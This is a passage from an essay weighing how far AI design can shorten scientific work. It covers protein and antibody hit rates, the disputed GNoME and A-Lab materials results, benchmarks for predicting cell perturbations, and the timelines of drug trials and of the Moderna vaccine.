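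Published hit rates for antibodies run from 0.1 to 39 per cent, according to *Agent-guided de novo design of nanobody binders against a novel cancer target*. The paper cautions that these rates are hard to compare, because laboratories define a hit differently, choose targets of different difficulty, and filter their designs more or less strictly before testing. Several developers have published figures for their own systems: Chai Discovery for Chai-2 in *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025), Latent Labs for Latent-X2 in *Drug-like antibodies with low immunogenicity in human panels designed with Latent-X2* (2025), Galux for GaluxDesign in *Precision at Every Scale*, and Germinal's developers in *Efficient generation of epitope-targeted de novo antibodies with Germinal*.

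| System | Who reports the figures | Designs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-2 | Chai Discovery | Up to 20 per target | At least one hit on half of 52 targets |
| Latent-X2 | Latent Labs | 4 to 24 per target for each type of antibody | At least one hit on 9 of 18 targets |
| GaluxDesign | Galux | 50 per binding site | 10.5% of designs bound, with hits on 7 of 8 sites |
| Germinal | Its developers | A small number per target | 4 to 22% success on four targets |
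| Claude models (small proteins, not antibodies) | Anthropic, from measurements by two outside laboratories | 30 per target in each campaign | 27% of designs bound, with hits on 14 of 15 targets |

Every developer in the table has an interest in reporting a high number and can choose which targets to publish, but their figures agree on the general scale. Researchers once tested tens of thousands of candidates to find a binder and now often find one among a few dozen, though the two systems with the fewest designs per target failed on half their targets. The Institute for Protein Design's *Teaching AI to build antibodies from scratch* also describes complete antibodies designed by computer without immunised animals or "extensive screening".

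### Fewer tests, but not always fewer rounds

If the hit rate is h and failures are independent, a laboratory must test about

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − h)

designs to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. At a hit rate of 0.1 per cent, n is about 3,000. At 27 per cent it is 10.

That saves a lot of material and labour, but it is less certain to save time, because researchers can test even thousands of designs in one round. It does save time when the first hits are good enough to use, because researchers can then skip further rounds of improvement. Chai Discovery reports that many of its antibodies bound strongly after a single round.

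The remaining round of laboratory work now takes much longer than the design work. Chai Discovery reports that making and testing its designs takes less than two weeks. If design takes two days and laboratory work takes two weeks, an infinitely fast designer would save only two days out of sixteen. Two weeks is still quick for biology, but a binder intended as a drug must then go through much slower tests in animals and people.

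A binder is also far simpler than the device in the 2008 scenario, whose proteins must assemble themselves and respond to sound. The tests of the Claude models' designs measured only whether they stuck to their targets, and nobody measured the structure of any of them. If such a device needed five new proteins, and an AI's first choice for each worked half the time, as in the Anthropic test, all five would work about 3 per cent of the time, assuming the failures were independent. Ordering thirty candidates for each protein would greatly improve the AI's chances, but someone would have to test them before combining the ones that worked. The process would then take at least two rounds instead of the single delivery in the story.

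## Materials: whether computed compounds can be made

To make a new protein, a laboratory can insert the matching DNA into living cells, which will usually produce it. Chemists have no equally general method for making inorganic crystals, such as those in battery electrodes, computer chips and most ceramics. Each new crystal may need its own ingredients, temperature and heating time. A computer can therefore design a good crystal that nobody knows how to make, so materials are a harder test than proteins of how far thought can replace laboratory work.

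### How a computer judges a crystal

To predict whether a proposed crystal is stable, researchers calculate its energy and compare it with the energy of every known compound, or mixture of compounds, that the same atoms could form instead. If one of these has less energy, the crystal will tend to turn into it. Researchers usually give the energy difference in meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom. A small difference may not matter in practice. Diamond, for example, lasts even though it is slightly less stable than graphite.

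The energy depends on the electrons, and Naam noted that the exact equation can't practically be solved for more than a few of them. The smallest unit of table salt has 28 electrons. If each electron could be at any point on a grid with ten points along each of three directions, an exact description would need a number for every combination of 28 positions. That comes to 10^(3 × 28) = 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

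Density functional theory (DFT), the standard way around this problem, tracks only the density of electrons at each point, which takes 1,000 numbers on the same grid. The energy of the electrons is then

E[n] = T[n] + V[n] + H[n] + X[n].

Here n is the density, T is the energy of the electrons' motion, V is their attraction to the nuclei, and H is their average repulsion from one another. X covers whatever the other terms leave out. Physicists have proved that an exact X exists but have no usable formula for it, so they approximate it.

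Better approximations take much longer to compute. Computing time grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons with a simple version of DFT, and as the fourth power with GW, a more accurate method. The table is based on a hypothetical computer that handles 100 electrons in one minute with simple DFT and in 100 minutes with GW.

| Electrons | Simple DFT | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
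| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Even the slow method makes errors. A material's band gap is a range of energies that its electrons cannot have, and it determines the colour of an LED, for example. Simple DFT often underestimates the gap by half or more. The fullest version of GW comes much closer but still misses the measured value by 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide. Neural networks trained on DFT results run far faster than DFT but reproduce its errors. No calculation for pure silicon can give the exact band gap of a particular piece, because the gap also depends on impurities that someone would have to measure.

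A superintelligence might find a much better approximation for X, since nobody has proved how accurate a fast calculation can be. If it needed only one good battery material, it could also ignore every compound that DFT handles badly, much as Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to choose proteins that fold predictably. Rough calculations are also good enough to rule out most of a long list of candidates before any laboratory work. The limits of simulation are therefore a weaker obstacle to finding some material that works than to predicting everything about a given material.

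Standard DFT calculations also describe crystals at absolute zero. In a hot furnace, atoms settle into the arrangement with the lowest free energy,

F = E − TS,

where T is now the temperature and S is the entropy, which grows with the number of arrangements open to the atoms. When two elements share a set of sites equally and at random, the entropy is k ln 2 per site, where k is Boltzmann's constant. This lowers the free energy by 76 meV per site at 1,000 °C and by nothing at absolute zero. Unless a tidy arrangement saves more energy than that, the hot crystal will be disordered, even if DFT predicts perfect order.

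The calculation also leaves out the reactions that produce the crystal. Ingredients that could in principle form the most stable compound may first form something else and react no further.

### A list of 380,000 crystals

In *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, Merchant and Cubuk (2023) reported that Google DeepMind's GNoME system had found 2.2 million new crystals. GNoME generated candidates by swapping elements in known crystals or arranging atoms at random. A neural network estimated each candidate's stability, and density functional theory (DFT) calculations checked the most promising ones. According to Graphcore's *Scaling Deep Learning for Materials Discovery*, the team periodically retrained the network on the new DFT results and repeated the search. The rounds could be short because everything ran on computers. According to Berkeley Lab, the network learned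 from data that the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystals, had built up over a decade.

The 2.2 million crystals all looked stable when the team compared them with compounds already on record. Many would break down into other new candidates, however, and only about 380,000 still looked stable once the team also compared the new crystals with one another. The search had started from some 48,000 crystals that earlier work had identified as stable, so DeepMind claimed a roughly tenfold increase in known stable materials.

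Other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals by the time the GNoME paper appeared. This is good evidence that the method can identify real compounds. But those 736 are only 0.2 per cent of the list, and hardly anyone had tried to make the others, so this doesn't show how many would fail. A figure in the 2026 review *From prediction to realization* contrasts the millions of predicted structures with the several hundred that chemists had made at publication.

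Two experienced materials chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri, then looked through parts of the list. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (2024), they reported "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once credible, new and useful. More than 18,000 entries contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that exist only in minute quantities. A ton of uranium, for example, yields less than a milligram of actinium. Another 23,500 or so entries contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium, which brings the radioactive share of the list to about 11 per cent.

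Disorder was a much bigger problem. Many entries place nearly identical elements, such as terbium and samarium, on separate sites, although in a real crystal they would almost certainly mix. Once Cheetham and Seshadri allowed for mixing, many of the "new" crystals turned out to be slight variations on old ones. They picked ten entries at random and matched every one to a known structure. This suggests that new structures are a minority, but the sample is small. If a quarter of the list had new structures, ten random picks would still miss them all about 6 per cent of the time.

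A 2025 feature in Nature reports a larger check by the chemist Johannes Margraf and colleagues, who trained a model on measured crystals to predict which compounds would be disordered. The model predicted disorder in 80 to 84 per cent of the compounds on GNoME's stable list. If that is right, between 60,000 and 76,000 ordered crystals would remain, more than the 48,000 the search started from. The disordered compounds may still be possible to make, and chemists will already have made some of them, but their properties could differ from the computed ones.

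DeepMind said it stood by "all claims" in the paper, according to Silicon Republic. But Cubuk, who has since left the company, told Nature that many of the ordered structures would probably turn out to be disordered, and that the tool was meant to point researchers towards compounds worth investigating. DeepMind also says that GNoME's structures helped chemists make several previously unknown caesium compounds. Cheetham and Seshadri think the underlying approach is sound, because the proposed mixtures of elements are mostly believable. They mainly object to calling a computed compound a material before anyone has shown that it has any function.

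### A robot that makes powders

In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) tested how often compounds that calculations predict to be stable can be made. They used the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, where robots mix powders, heat them in one of four furnaces and measure the result with X-rays. Software trained on recipes from about 24,000 publications proposes up to five recipes for each target compound, based on similar compounds. If none produces a sample that is more than half target, another program uses the results to suggest new recipes.

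The original paper claimed 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. The corrected version counts 36 successes out of 57, with four unclear results and 17 failures. The targets were fairly convenient, because the team had excluded rare, toxic and radioactive elements and anything that would react with air, and had then chosen compounds whose ingredients were easy to get. The 63 per cent success rate therefore can't be applied to GNoME's whole list.

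Of the 36 successes, 30 came from recipes based on the literature. Published experiments on other compounds were therefore enough to find a way to make a little over half the targets, usually after a few tries. The other six successes needed new experiments whose results guided the next attempt. In all, the A-Lab tested 353 recipes, about ten for each compound it made.

The A-Lab recorded which pairs of substances reacted and what they formed. If a new recipe would lead to the same intermediate products as a failed one, the laboratory could skip the experiments at higher temperatures. This substitution of recorded results for new experiments could cut the number of possible recipes by up to 80 per cent. For one phosphate of calcium and iron, early recipes formed intermediate products that would release only 8 meV per atom on turning into the target, so the reaction stalled. The software found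 a route whose last step released 77 meV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70 per cent.

Computed stability did little to predict which targets would succeed, perhaps because all of them were stable or nearly so. Slow reactions hindered 11 of the 17 targets that failed, and the researchers later made two of these by regrinding the powder and heating it to a higher temperature. The calculation was probably wrong for only three others. For example, DFT rates a well-known oxide of lanthanum and manganese as highly unstable, which made a competing compound look more stable than it probably is.

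Making such compounds by hand is slow and unpredictable. Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the A-Lab study, says in Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab* that a chemist may make a compound in two weeks, or spend six months and get nowhere. The A-Lab averaged about two compounds a day. The comparison is uneven because the lab worked on many targets at once and accepted samples that were nearly half impurities. But the gain is too large for these differences to explain all of it, and much of it came from machines that did physical work around the clock.

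### Whether the powders were new

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They examined all 43 products in the original A-Lab paper, including two that the A-Lab researchers had finished by hand.

The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction, in which a powder scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks. Its software compared this pattern with the one predicted for the target, but an ordered crystal and its disordered version can give almost the same pattern. One target was an oxide of lead, tin and antimony, with tin and antimony on separate sites. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony has 51, so they scatter X-rays almost equally. Chemists had already reported the disordered version, in which the two elements share sites, in the 1980s.

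The original paper classed 36 of the products as full successes. In 24 of these, Leeman and colleagues found no evidence of the predicted order, although a disordered version was already known. In 18, the proposed structure fitted the measurements very badly. (Some products had both problems.)

Ceder replied in Nature that the A-Lab had made the compounds it claimed, without any recipe for them, and that chemists normally count a disordered version of a predicted crystal as a success. Szymanski and colleagues explain in their 2026 *Author Correction* that "new" was supposed to mean new to the laboratory's software, not necessarily to science. They dropped one compound because it had been in the software's training data by mistake, and they rechecked the other 40 claims by hand and confirmed 36.

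In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues largely concede the point about discovery. Whether the software correctly identified the A-Lab's products is still in dispute. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, while Szymanski and colleagues had the original data, and outside reviewers assessed their second analysis. But disordered versions of the compounds counted as successes in that analysis, so it doesn't show that the A-Lab made the ordered crystals DFT had predicted.

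This case partly supports both sides of the older argument about thought and experiment. Leeman and colleagues reached a different conclusion without making new powders, by thinking harder about existing measurements and what chemists already knew, as Yudkowsky would expect of a better reasoner. A cleverer program could also have worked out that tin and antimony were likely to mix. But proving that they had mixed in this sample would require a different kind of measurement.

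### From a wanted property to a useful material

Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystals to match a property the user wants, rather than listing stable crystals and searching them for useful ones. Its developers told Nature that this is much more efficient than creating millions of candidates. In the 2025 paper on the system, the team asked for a material with a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 200 gigapascals. Chemists made one of the proposed compounds, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, and measured 169 gigapascals, about 15 per cent below the target.

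That is close enough to be useful in a first round, but one compound isn't enough to establish a hit rate like the ones for designed proteins. The compound's tantalum and chromium atoms were also disordered. In a 2025 critique, the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued that the product had been reported decades earlier and was already in MatterGen's training data. If he is right, the experiment still tested the prediction of a property, but not MatterGen's ability to invent a material.

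A correct prediction of one property may also not be enough to make a material useful. Researchers at Meta and the Georgia Institute of Technology used DFT and AI to find more than 100 porous materials that should bind carbon dioxide strongly, in the hope of removing it from the air. The chemist Berend Smit told Nature that the candidates weren't viable for that purpose. In *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, Smit and Garcia (2026) attribute the limits of AI in this field to scarce data and the complexity of synthesis, and call for combining AI with chemical knowledge. AlphaFold was trained on a large archive of measured protein structures. Chemists have a similar archive of crystal structures, but much less data on how to make a given crystal or how it will perform in a device.

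In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the truth of the research in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 paper by an MIT doctoral student, and asked for the paper's withdrawal. The paper had seemed to be direct evidence that AI speeds up the whole process. It described an AI tool given to 1,018 scientists at a large American company, and reported that they discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents, and that product innovation rose by 17 per cent. Given MIT's statement, these figures are not evidence of either large or small gains. The A-Lab and GNoME studies measure the speed of particular steps, and neither compares the useful products of scientists with and without AI.

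### How long each stage takes

Even in one unusually fast battery project, the main computer search took less than 2 per cent of the time. Microsoft and the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory searched 32 million candidates for a solid electrolyte, the part of a battery that carries charge between its electrodes. In January 2024 they announced that computers had cut the list to 18 in about 80 hours. Chemists then made and tested one of the candidates, and the project had a working prototype battery in less than nine months.

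The later stages can take much longer. John Goodenough's group reported in 1980 that lithium cobalt oxide worked as a battery electrode. Akira Yoshino built a prototype of the modern lithium-ion battery in 1985, and Sony began selling one in 1991.

| Stage | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing a compound | Microsoft's search for an electrolyte | About 80 hours |
| Making it | 36 compounds in the A-Lab | 17 days |
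| Showing that it works in a device | Prototype with Microsoft's electrolyte | Under nine months from the start of the project |
| Bringing it to market | Lithium-ion battery, from prototype to sale | Six years |

If AI had cut the five years before Yoshino's prototype to nine months and left the remaining six years unchanged, the battery could have gone on sale after less than seven years instead of eleven, a speed-up of about 1.6 times. To do much better, an AI would have to shorten those six years as well.

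Testing takes some of that time. A battery charged daily for ten years goes through about 3,650 cycles. A laboratory that completes a cycle every two hours can run them in ten months, and it can test thousands of batteries at once. But batteries also age while they sit unused. Heating them speeds this up, though researchers have to check that a month in the heat does the same damage as a year at a cooler temperature. A better theory of how batteries fail would reduce the number of checks.

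Making a compound in bulk is a separate problem. The A-Lab makes a few grams of each powder, enough to test in a small device, whereas the battery of one electric car needs about 100 kilograms of electrode material. A method that works in a crucible may be too expensive in a large furnace or give too uneven a product, and a new factory takes years to build. From the start, a good designer would therefore prefer compounds that existing plants can make from cheap ingredients, even if a slightly better crystal were available.

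## Cells and medicines: how much testing time can be removed

Kelly expected that simulated cells would need to be checked against real ones. Medicines also need tests in animals and patients, which take even longer. Researchers now have early cell simulations, and a few medicines designed with the help of computers have reached large trials, so there is some evidence about which of these steps have become faster.

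### Predicting how a cell responds

A "virtual cell" is usually a model that predicts how turning one gene up or down changes the activity of a cell's other genes. Laboratories measure these changes with an experiment called Perturb-seq. They alter the chosen gene with CRISPR, then measure the RNA from thousands of genes in single cells, because a cell copies a gene into RNA when the gene is active. The model predicts the result from the gene activity of untreated cells and the name of the altered gene. It is much narrower than a simulation of a whole cell, and it doesn't predict how a cell ages or whether a patient gets better.

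People have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which can form about 200 million pairs, and the same pair can have different effects in a liver cell and a nerve cell. No laboratory could test all these combinations, so a reliable model would replace a great many experiments.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep learning models with some deliberately crude methods. In one test, the models learned from cells in which researchers had turned up one of 100 genes, or one of 62 pairs, and then had to predict the effects of 62 other pairs. The crude method simply added the two separate effects:

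predicted activity = y_A + y_B − y_0.

Here y_A and y_B are the logarithmic activity levels after altering each gene alone, and y_0 is the level in untreated cells. If altering the first gene raises another gene's activity by two units and altering the second raises it by one, the method predicts that altering both will raise it by three. All seven models made larger errors than this method.

Adding two genes' separate effects can't predict surprises, where the genes together do something that neither does alone. But the models were no better at finding surprises than a method that always predicted no change. In another test, on single genes missing from the training data, none of the models consistently beat a prediction of the average effect in that data.

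A simple linear model did consistently win when it had learned from Perturb-seq experiments on a different type of cell, which shows that experiments on one type of cell can replace some experiments on another. Learning from millions of undisturbed cells helped only a little. This fits Kelly's claim that the existing literature lacks the answers, since watching undisturbed cells doesn't reveal what a disturbance would do. The study used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines, which may behave differently from healthy tissue.

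A much larger contest, described in Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, had a similar outcome. Arc, a non-profit in California, altered 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells and measured about 300,000 cells. More than 1,200 teams tried to predict results that Arc had held back. Their models got better at telling the effects of different genes apart and at identifying which genes would respond, but they didn't consistently beat simple baselines on every measure. Almost all of them had a higher average error across all genes than the baselines. The winning team had found that AI alone didn't reliably beat statistics, so it gave its model simple statistics as inputs, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data.

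How well a model appears to perform depends heavily on the measure used. If 200 of 20,000 genes respond to a change, a model that predicts no response at all is right for 99 per cent of them. *The Delta Gap* (2026) makes this complaint in its full title, which calls the task "far harder than global correlation implies". In Arc's contest, teams could also raise one score by exaggerating the size of every predicted change.

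Developers have claimed better results in 2026. Google DeepMind says in *CellGemma* that its model of the same name captures nearly 50 per cent more biological signal than a simple average. Myllia Biotechnology, which sells the kind of data that such models need, says in *A Landmark STATE Model Publication in Cell* that Arc's model, State, is 50 per cent better than earlier methods at distinguishing the effects of different changes. *VCBench* (2026) cites a *Nature Biotechnology* paper from the same year titled "Deep learning perturbation models can outperform baselines on calibrated metrics".

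Newer evidence also supports the other side. In *Systema*, simple averages did about as well as three established methods across ten datasets, and the comparison in *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* covers four more. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that "the jury is still out". The 2025 finding therefore no longer holds for every model on every measure, but nobody has clearly overturned it.

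Arc set a harder and more useful task in 2026. Entrants had to predict responses in six cell lines without seeing any altered cells from those lines. This is useful because, as Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains, many important cells, such as rare or diseased ones, are difficult or impossible to experiment on directly. Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, announced in November that it had won against about 1,500 competitors. It had trained its model on an atlas of experiments covering more than 200 cell lines, which suggests that it needed a very large number of new experiments to win. The announcement doesn't compare the model with a simple average, so it doesn't show whether the best models now clearly beat one.

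Biohub (2026), a research organisation, thinks an accurate model of the cell will take "orders of magnitude more data" than exists, and has committed $500 million to collecting such data. Measuring more cells may not be enough. Cellular Intelligence reports a study in which noisy measurements limited models' performance, and notes that many current methods detect fewer than half of the RNA molecules in a cell. A more capable model could make better use of the molecules detected, but its estimates of the rest would often be guesses.

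Still, collecting this data needn't take long. Structural biologists took half a century to fill the archive that trained AlphaFold, mostly one protein at a time, while a single Perturb-seq experiment can cover thousands of genes, and the cells respond within days. In biology, Kelly's argument about slow experiments therefore applies most to testing in patients, rather than in cultured cells.

### Where a medicine's years go

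A new drug goes through laboratory and animal work, three phases of trials in people, and a review by a regulator. The trial figures in the table come from the American trade association BIO and its partners, who followed drug programmes from 2011 to 2020. The figures for laboratory and animal work are estimates that Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published in 2010.

| Stage | Main question | Average time (years) | Share that succeed |
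|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | Does a compound hit its target, and does it look safe enough to try? | 5.5 | 35% |
| Phase 1 | What dose can people tolerate? | 2.3 | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Do patients seem to benefit? | 3.6 | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Do the benefits hold up in a large group and outweigh the harms? | 3.3 | 58% |
| Review | Does the regulator accept the evidence? | 1.3 | 91% |

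A successful drug takes 16 years in all. The chance that a drug entering phase 1 wins approval is 0.52 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906, or 7.9 per cent. This agrees with Arc Institute's figure that about 90 per cent of drugs fail in trials.

If an AI did all the discovery work instantly, the successful drug would still take 10.5 years, so development would be about 1.5 times as fast. Even that overstates the speedup, because about a year of the early work consists of safety tests, many of them on animals.

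Now suppose that discovery took as long as before but the AI chose better candidates, halving the failure rate in each of the three trial phases. The success rates would rise to 76, 64 and 79 per cent, and the chance of approval to 35 per cent. A successful drug would still take 16 years, but better candidates would help more than faster discovery once the failed drugs are counted.

Candidates spend an average of only 4.8 years in trials and review, because most drop out early. This figure assumes that a failed phase lasts as long as a successful one. There are 12.7 candidates for each approval, and together they spend about 61 years in trials and review, most of it on drugs that fail. The last column of the next table covers an extreme case, in which a team starts each new candidate only after the previous one has failed.

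| Change | Candidates per approval | Years of trials and review per approval | Total years if each candidate follows the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 61 | 131 |
| Instant discovery | 12.7 | 61 | 61 |
| Half the failures in each trial phase | 2.9 | 20 | 36 |
| Both | 2.9 | 20 | 20 |

If hospitals, patients and money for trials stay limited, an AI that only designs drugs faster will not increase the number of trials, and more drugs will wait to be tested. If the AI also halved the number of failures, the same trials would produce three times as many approved drugs.

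Companies test many unrelated candidates at once, so nobody waits 131 years, and choosing better candidates mainly saves money. It saves calendar time when researchers have to learn from one failure before they can think of the next idea. Alzheimer's disease has been much closer to the second case.

Drugs often fail in phase 2 because they block or activate their target, usually a protein, as intended, but the disease doesn't improve. A better molecule wouldn't have helped, because the target was the wrong choice. Existing data can improve that choice. Eric Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that a drug is 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetic evidence links its target to the disease. Inherited differences between people in effect already provide some of the evidence a trial would, and a better reasoner might find more such links.

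### What AI-assisted drugs have done

Rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the best test so far of an AI's choice of both target and molecule. The disease scars the lungs, and existing drugs slow it but don't reverse it. According to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), the company's software chose the protein TNIK as the target, and generative AI then designed the molecule. DonanımHaber's Turkish news report *Tamamen yapay zeka ile tasarlanan bir ilaç* says that early discovery took 18 months and involved testing 78 molecules, whereas a drug usually needs four to five years to reach human trials. Insilico therefore seems to have saved two or three years.

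The phase 2a trial gave 71 Chinese patients either a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, mainly to check safety. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that the amount of air patients could forcefully breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo.

That is promising, but each of those two groups had fewer than twenty people. The published margins of error are about 88 millilitres for the drug and 96 for the placebo. The difference between the groups is 119 millilitres, with a margin of

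√(88² + 96²) ≈ 130.

The result is therefore barely compatible with no effect. Such a trend may not hold up in further testing. Recursion, another company that uses AI to find drugs, saw encouraging signs in a small phase 2 trial of a treatment for a blood vessel disease, but dropped the drug in 2025 when longer follow-up didn't confirm them.

Insilico Medicine (2026) gave rentosertib to its first phase 3 patient in September 2026. The trial is due to enrol 320 people and treat them for 52 weeks. Its lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of the phase "under favorable conditions", or in about 2030. Insilico calls this the first phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI, which would mean that no such drug had already been approved.

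Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is further along. Two phase 3 trials enrolled 1,801 patients, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update*. Takeda, the drug's owner, reports that about 70 per cent of those who took it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. In a separate trial against Sotyktu, an approved psoriasis drug, more than 35 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the rate on Sotyktu. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is due to decide on approval in the first quarter of 2027.

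These results are far stronger than rentosertib's, but they're weaker evidence about AI. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes zasocitinib as "designed with AI" without explaining how. Nimbus, the company that developed it, worked with the software firm Schrödinger, whose programs mainly use physics to calculate how tightly a molecule will bind. Computation produced a better molecule but didn't have to find the target. Sotyktu already acts on the same protein, which other people's trials had shown to be a good target.

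This difference may also explain the overall record. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the trials of molecules discovered by AI-focused companies. In phase 1, 21 of 24 succeeded (88 per cent, against 52 per cent for the industry), and in phase 2, 4 of 10 did (40 per cent, against 29). AI design seems to help in phase 1, which mostly tests whether the molecule is well made. Phase 2 tests whether the target matters to the disease. With only ten drugs, the true phase 2 rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent, so AI may have made target choice much better or slightly worse.

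Even well-funded companies have been slow to reach human trials. DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs was founded in 2021 to build on AlphaFold's success by developing medicines. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, promised trials by the end of 2025, then moved the date to the end of 2026, according to CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*. By the middle of 2026 the company had not given a drug to a person, The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* reports. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) raised another $5 billion in November, it still described its work as "setting the stage for clinical entry".

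AI has also helped a medicine reach patients faster by finding a new use for an existing drug. In February 2020 researchers at the British company BenevolentAI used its software to search for existing drugs that might help against COVID-19, and suggested baricitinib, an arthritis pill. The FDA allowed its emergency use in November and fully approved it for COVID-19 in 2022. The clues were already in the literature, contrary to what Kelly would have expected, and doctors knew a good deal about the drug's safety, so the developers could skip years of work. They still had to run trials to find out whether it helped.

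### A vaccine designed in two days

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine is close to a natural experiment on what happens when design takes almost no time. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the vaccine's sequence two days later.

| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January | Final design | 2 |
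| 7 February | First batch for human trials | 27 |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives a dose | 65 |
| 27 July | Phase 3 begins | 198 |
| 16 November | First result on effectiveness | 310 |
| 18 December | Emergency authorisation by the FDA | 342 |

An infinitely fast designer would have saved two days out of 342. The design took only two days in 2020 because researchers had already spent years experimenting on related coronaviruses and had found that two small changes would hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognise.

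The other 340 days count against Kelly in a different way. Vaccines had commonly taken ten years or more, and the mumps vaccine, often cited as the previous record, took about four. In 2020, governments paid billions of dollars so that companies could build up production before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Companies overlapped trial phases, regulators read the data as they came in, and Moderna recruited 30,000 volunteers in under three months. The immune system didn't respond any faster than before, so institutions must have caused much of the usual delay.

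The circumstances were also unusually favourable. The virus was spreading so fast that the trial soon had enough infections, 196 in the main analysis, to compare the two groups. If infections had been ten times rarer, Moderna would have needed about 300,000 volunteers or a much longer trial. The first choice of target was also right. An emergency programme can shorten trials, but it can't make up for a candidate that doesn't work, and researchers have spent four decades on HIV vaccines without success.

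### Which delays belong to the disease

Some of the remaining time was biological. Volunteers received their two doses 28 days apart, and the main analysis counted infections only from 14 days after the second. The FDA also wanted a typical volunteer to have two months of safety follow-up after the second dose. Together, the gap between doses and the safety period account for about 88 of the 144 days between the start of phase 3 and authorisation.

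For most drugs, biology accounts for a smaller share of the testing time. Rentosertib's phase 3 patients will take the drug for one year, but the whole process should last three or four years. The rest of the time goes to finding patients, preparing sites, analysing the data and waiting for the regulator. The first phase 3 dose came 15 months after the phase 2a results were published, a gap more than five times as long as the phase 2a treatment.

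If biology fixed a third of the 10.5 years of trials and review, the best possible organisation could cut them to 3.5 years. If discovery were also instant, a drug would take 3.5 years instead of 16, a speed-up of about 4.6 times. The one-third figure is only a guess from one trial, and the true share would vary widely between diseases. An AI could help by finding suitable patients in medical records or preparing documents for regulators, but it couldn't make patients volunteer or a government pay.

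Even the time that a disease takes isn't completely fixed, because a larger trial can detect a smaller difference. The number of patients needed in each group is roughly

n = 16 × (σ/δ)²,

where δ is the average difference between the groups and σ is the usual spread between patients. Suppose people with lung fibrosis lose 200 millilitres of capacity a year and a drug halves the loss. The difference is 100 millilitres after 52 weeks but only 23 after 12. If the spread is the same at both times, the shorter trial needs about 19 times as many patients, which would turn rentosertib's 320 into some 6,000. It would also miss any harm that began in the tenth month.

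By the same formula, a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many patients. This is part of the reason Amodei can forecast a century of progress in biology within a decade while still keeping trials. The effect of a drug that reversed lung scarring would be clear within weeks.

Developers can also measure an early sign of the outcome, called a surrogate, rather than wait for the outcome itself. The great success of this approach is HIV, where researchers learned that the amount of virus in the blood predicts who will develop AIDS. They could then judge a treatment in months instead of waiting for patients to fall ill or die. Tests on Kelly's mice would need a similar surrogate for ageing.

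Surrogates can also mislead badly. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. When researchers later counted deaths in a trial, 63 of 755 patients on two of the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but killed people in another way. Researchers can trust a surrogate only if they know it reflects nearly all of a treatment's important effects, and a surrogate that works for one type of drug may fail for the next. A superintelligence might predict a drug's other effects from what people already know about the heart, but for a new kind of treatment someone would have to check.

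Running trials in parallel avoids that problem. In the British RECOVERY trial, hospitals tested several COVID-19 treatments at once and measured deaths within 28 days. About three months after enrolling their first patient, they showed that the steroid dexamethasone saves lives. Companies could also save up to 3.6 years by starting phase 3 before phase 2 has finished. But 71 per cent of drugs fail in phase 2, so most of those large trials would give thousands of patients a drug that a smaller trial was about to rule out. If half as many failed, the figure would be 36 per cent. Choosing better candidates would therefore save calendar time, because it would make overlapping the phases more reasonable.

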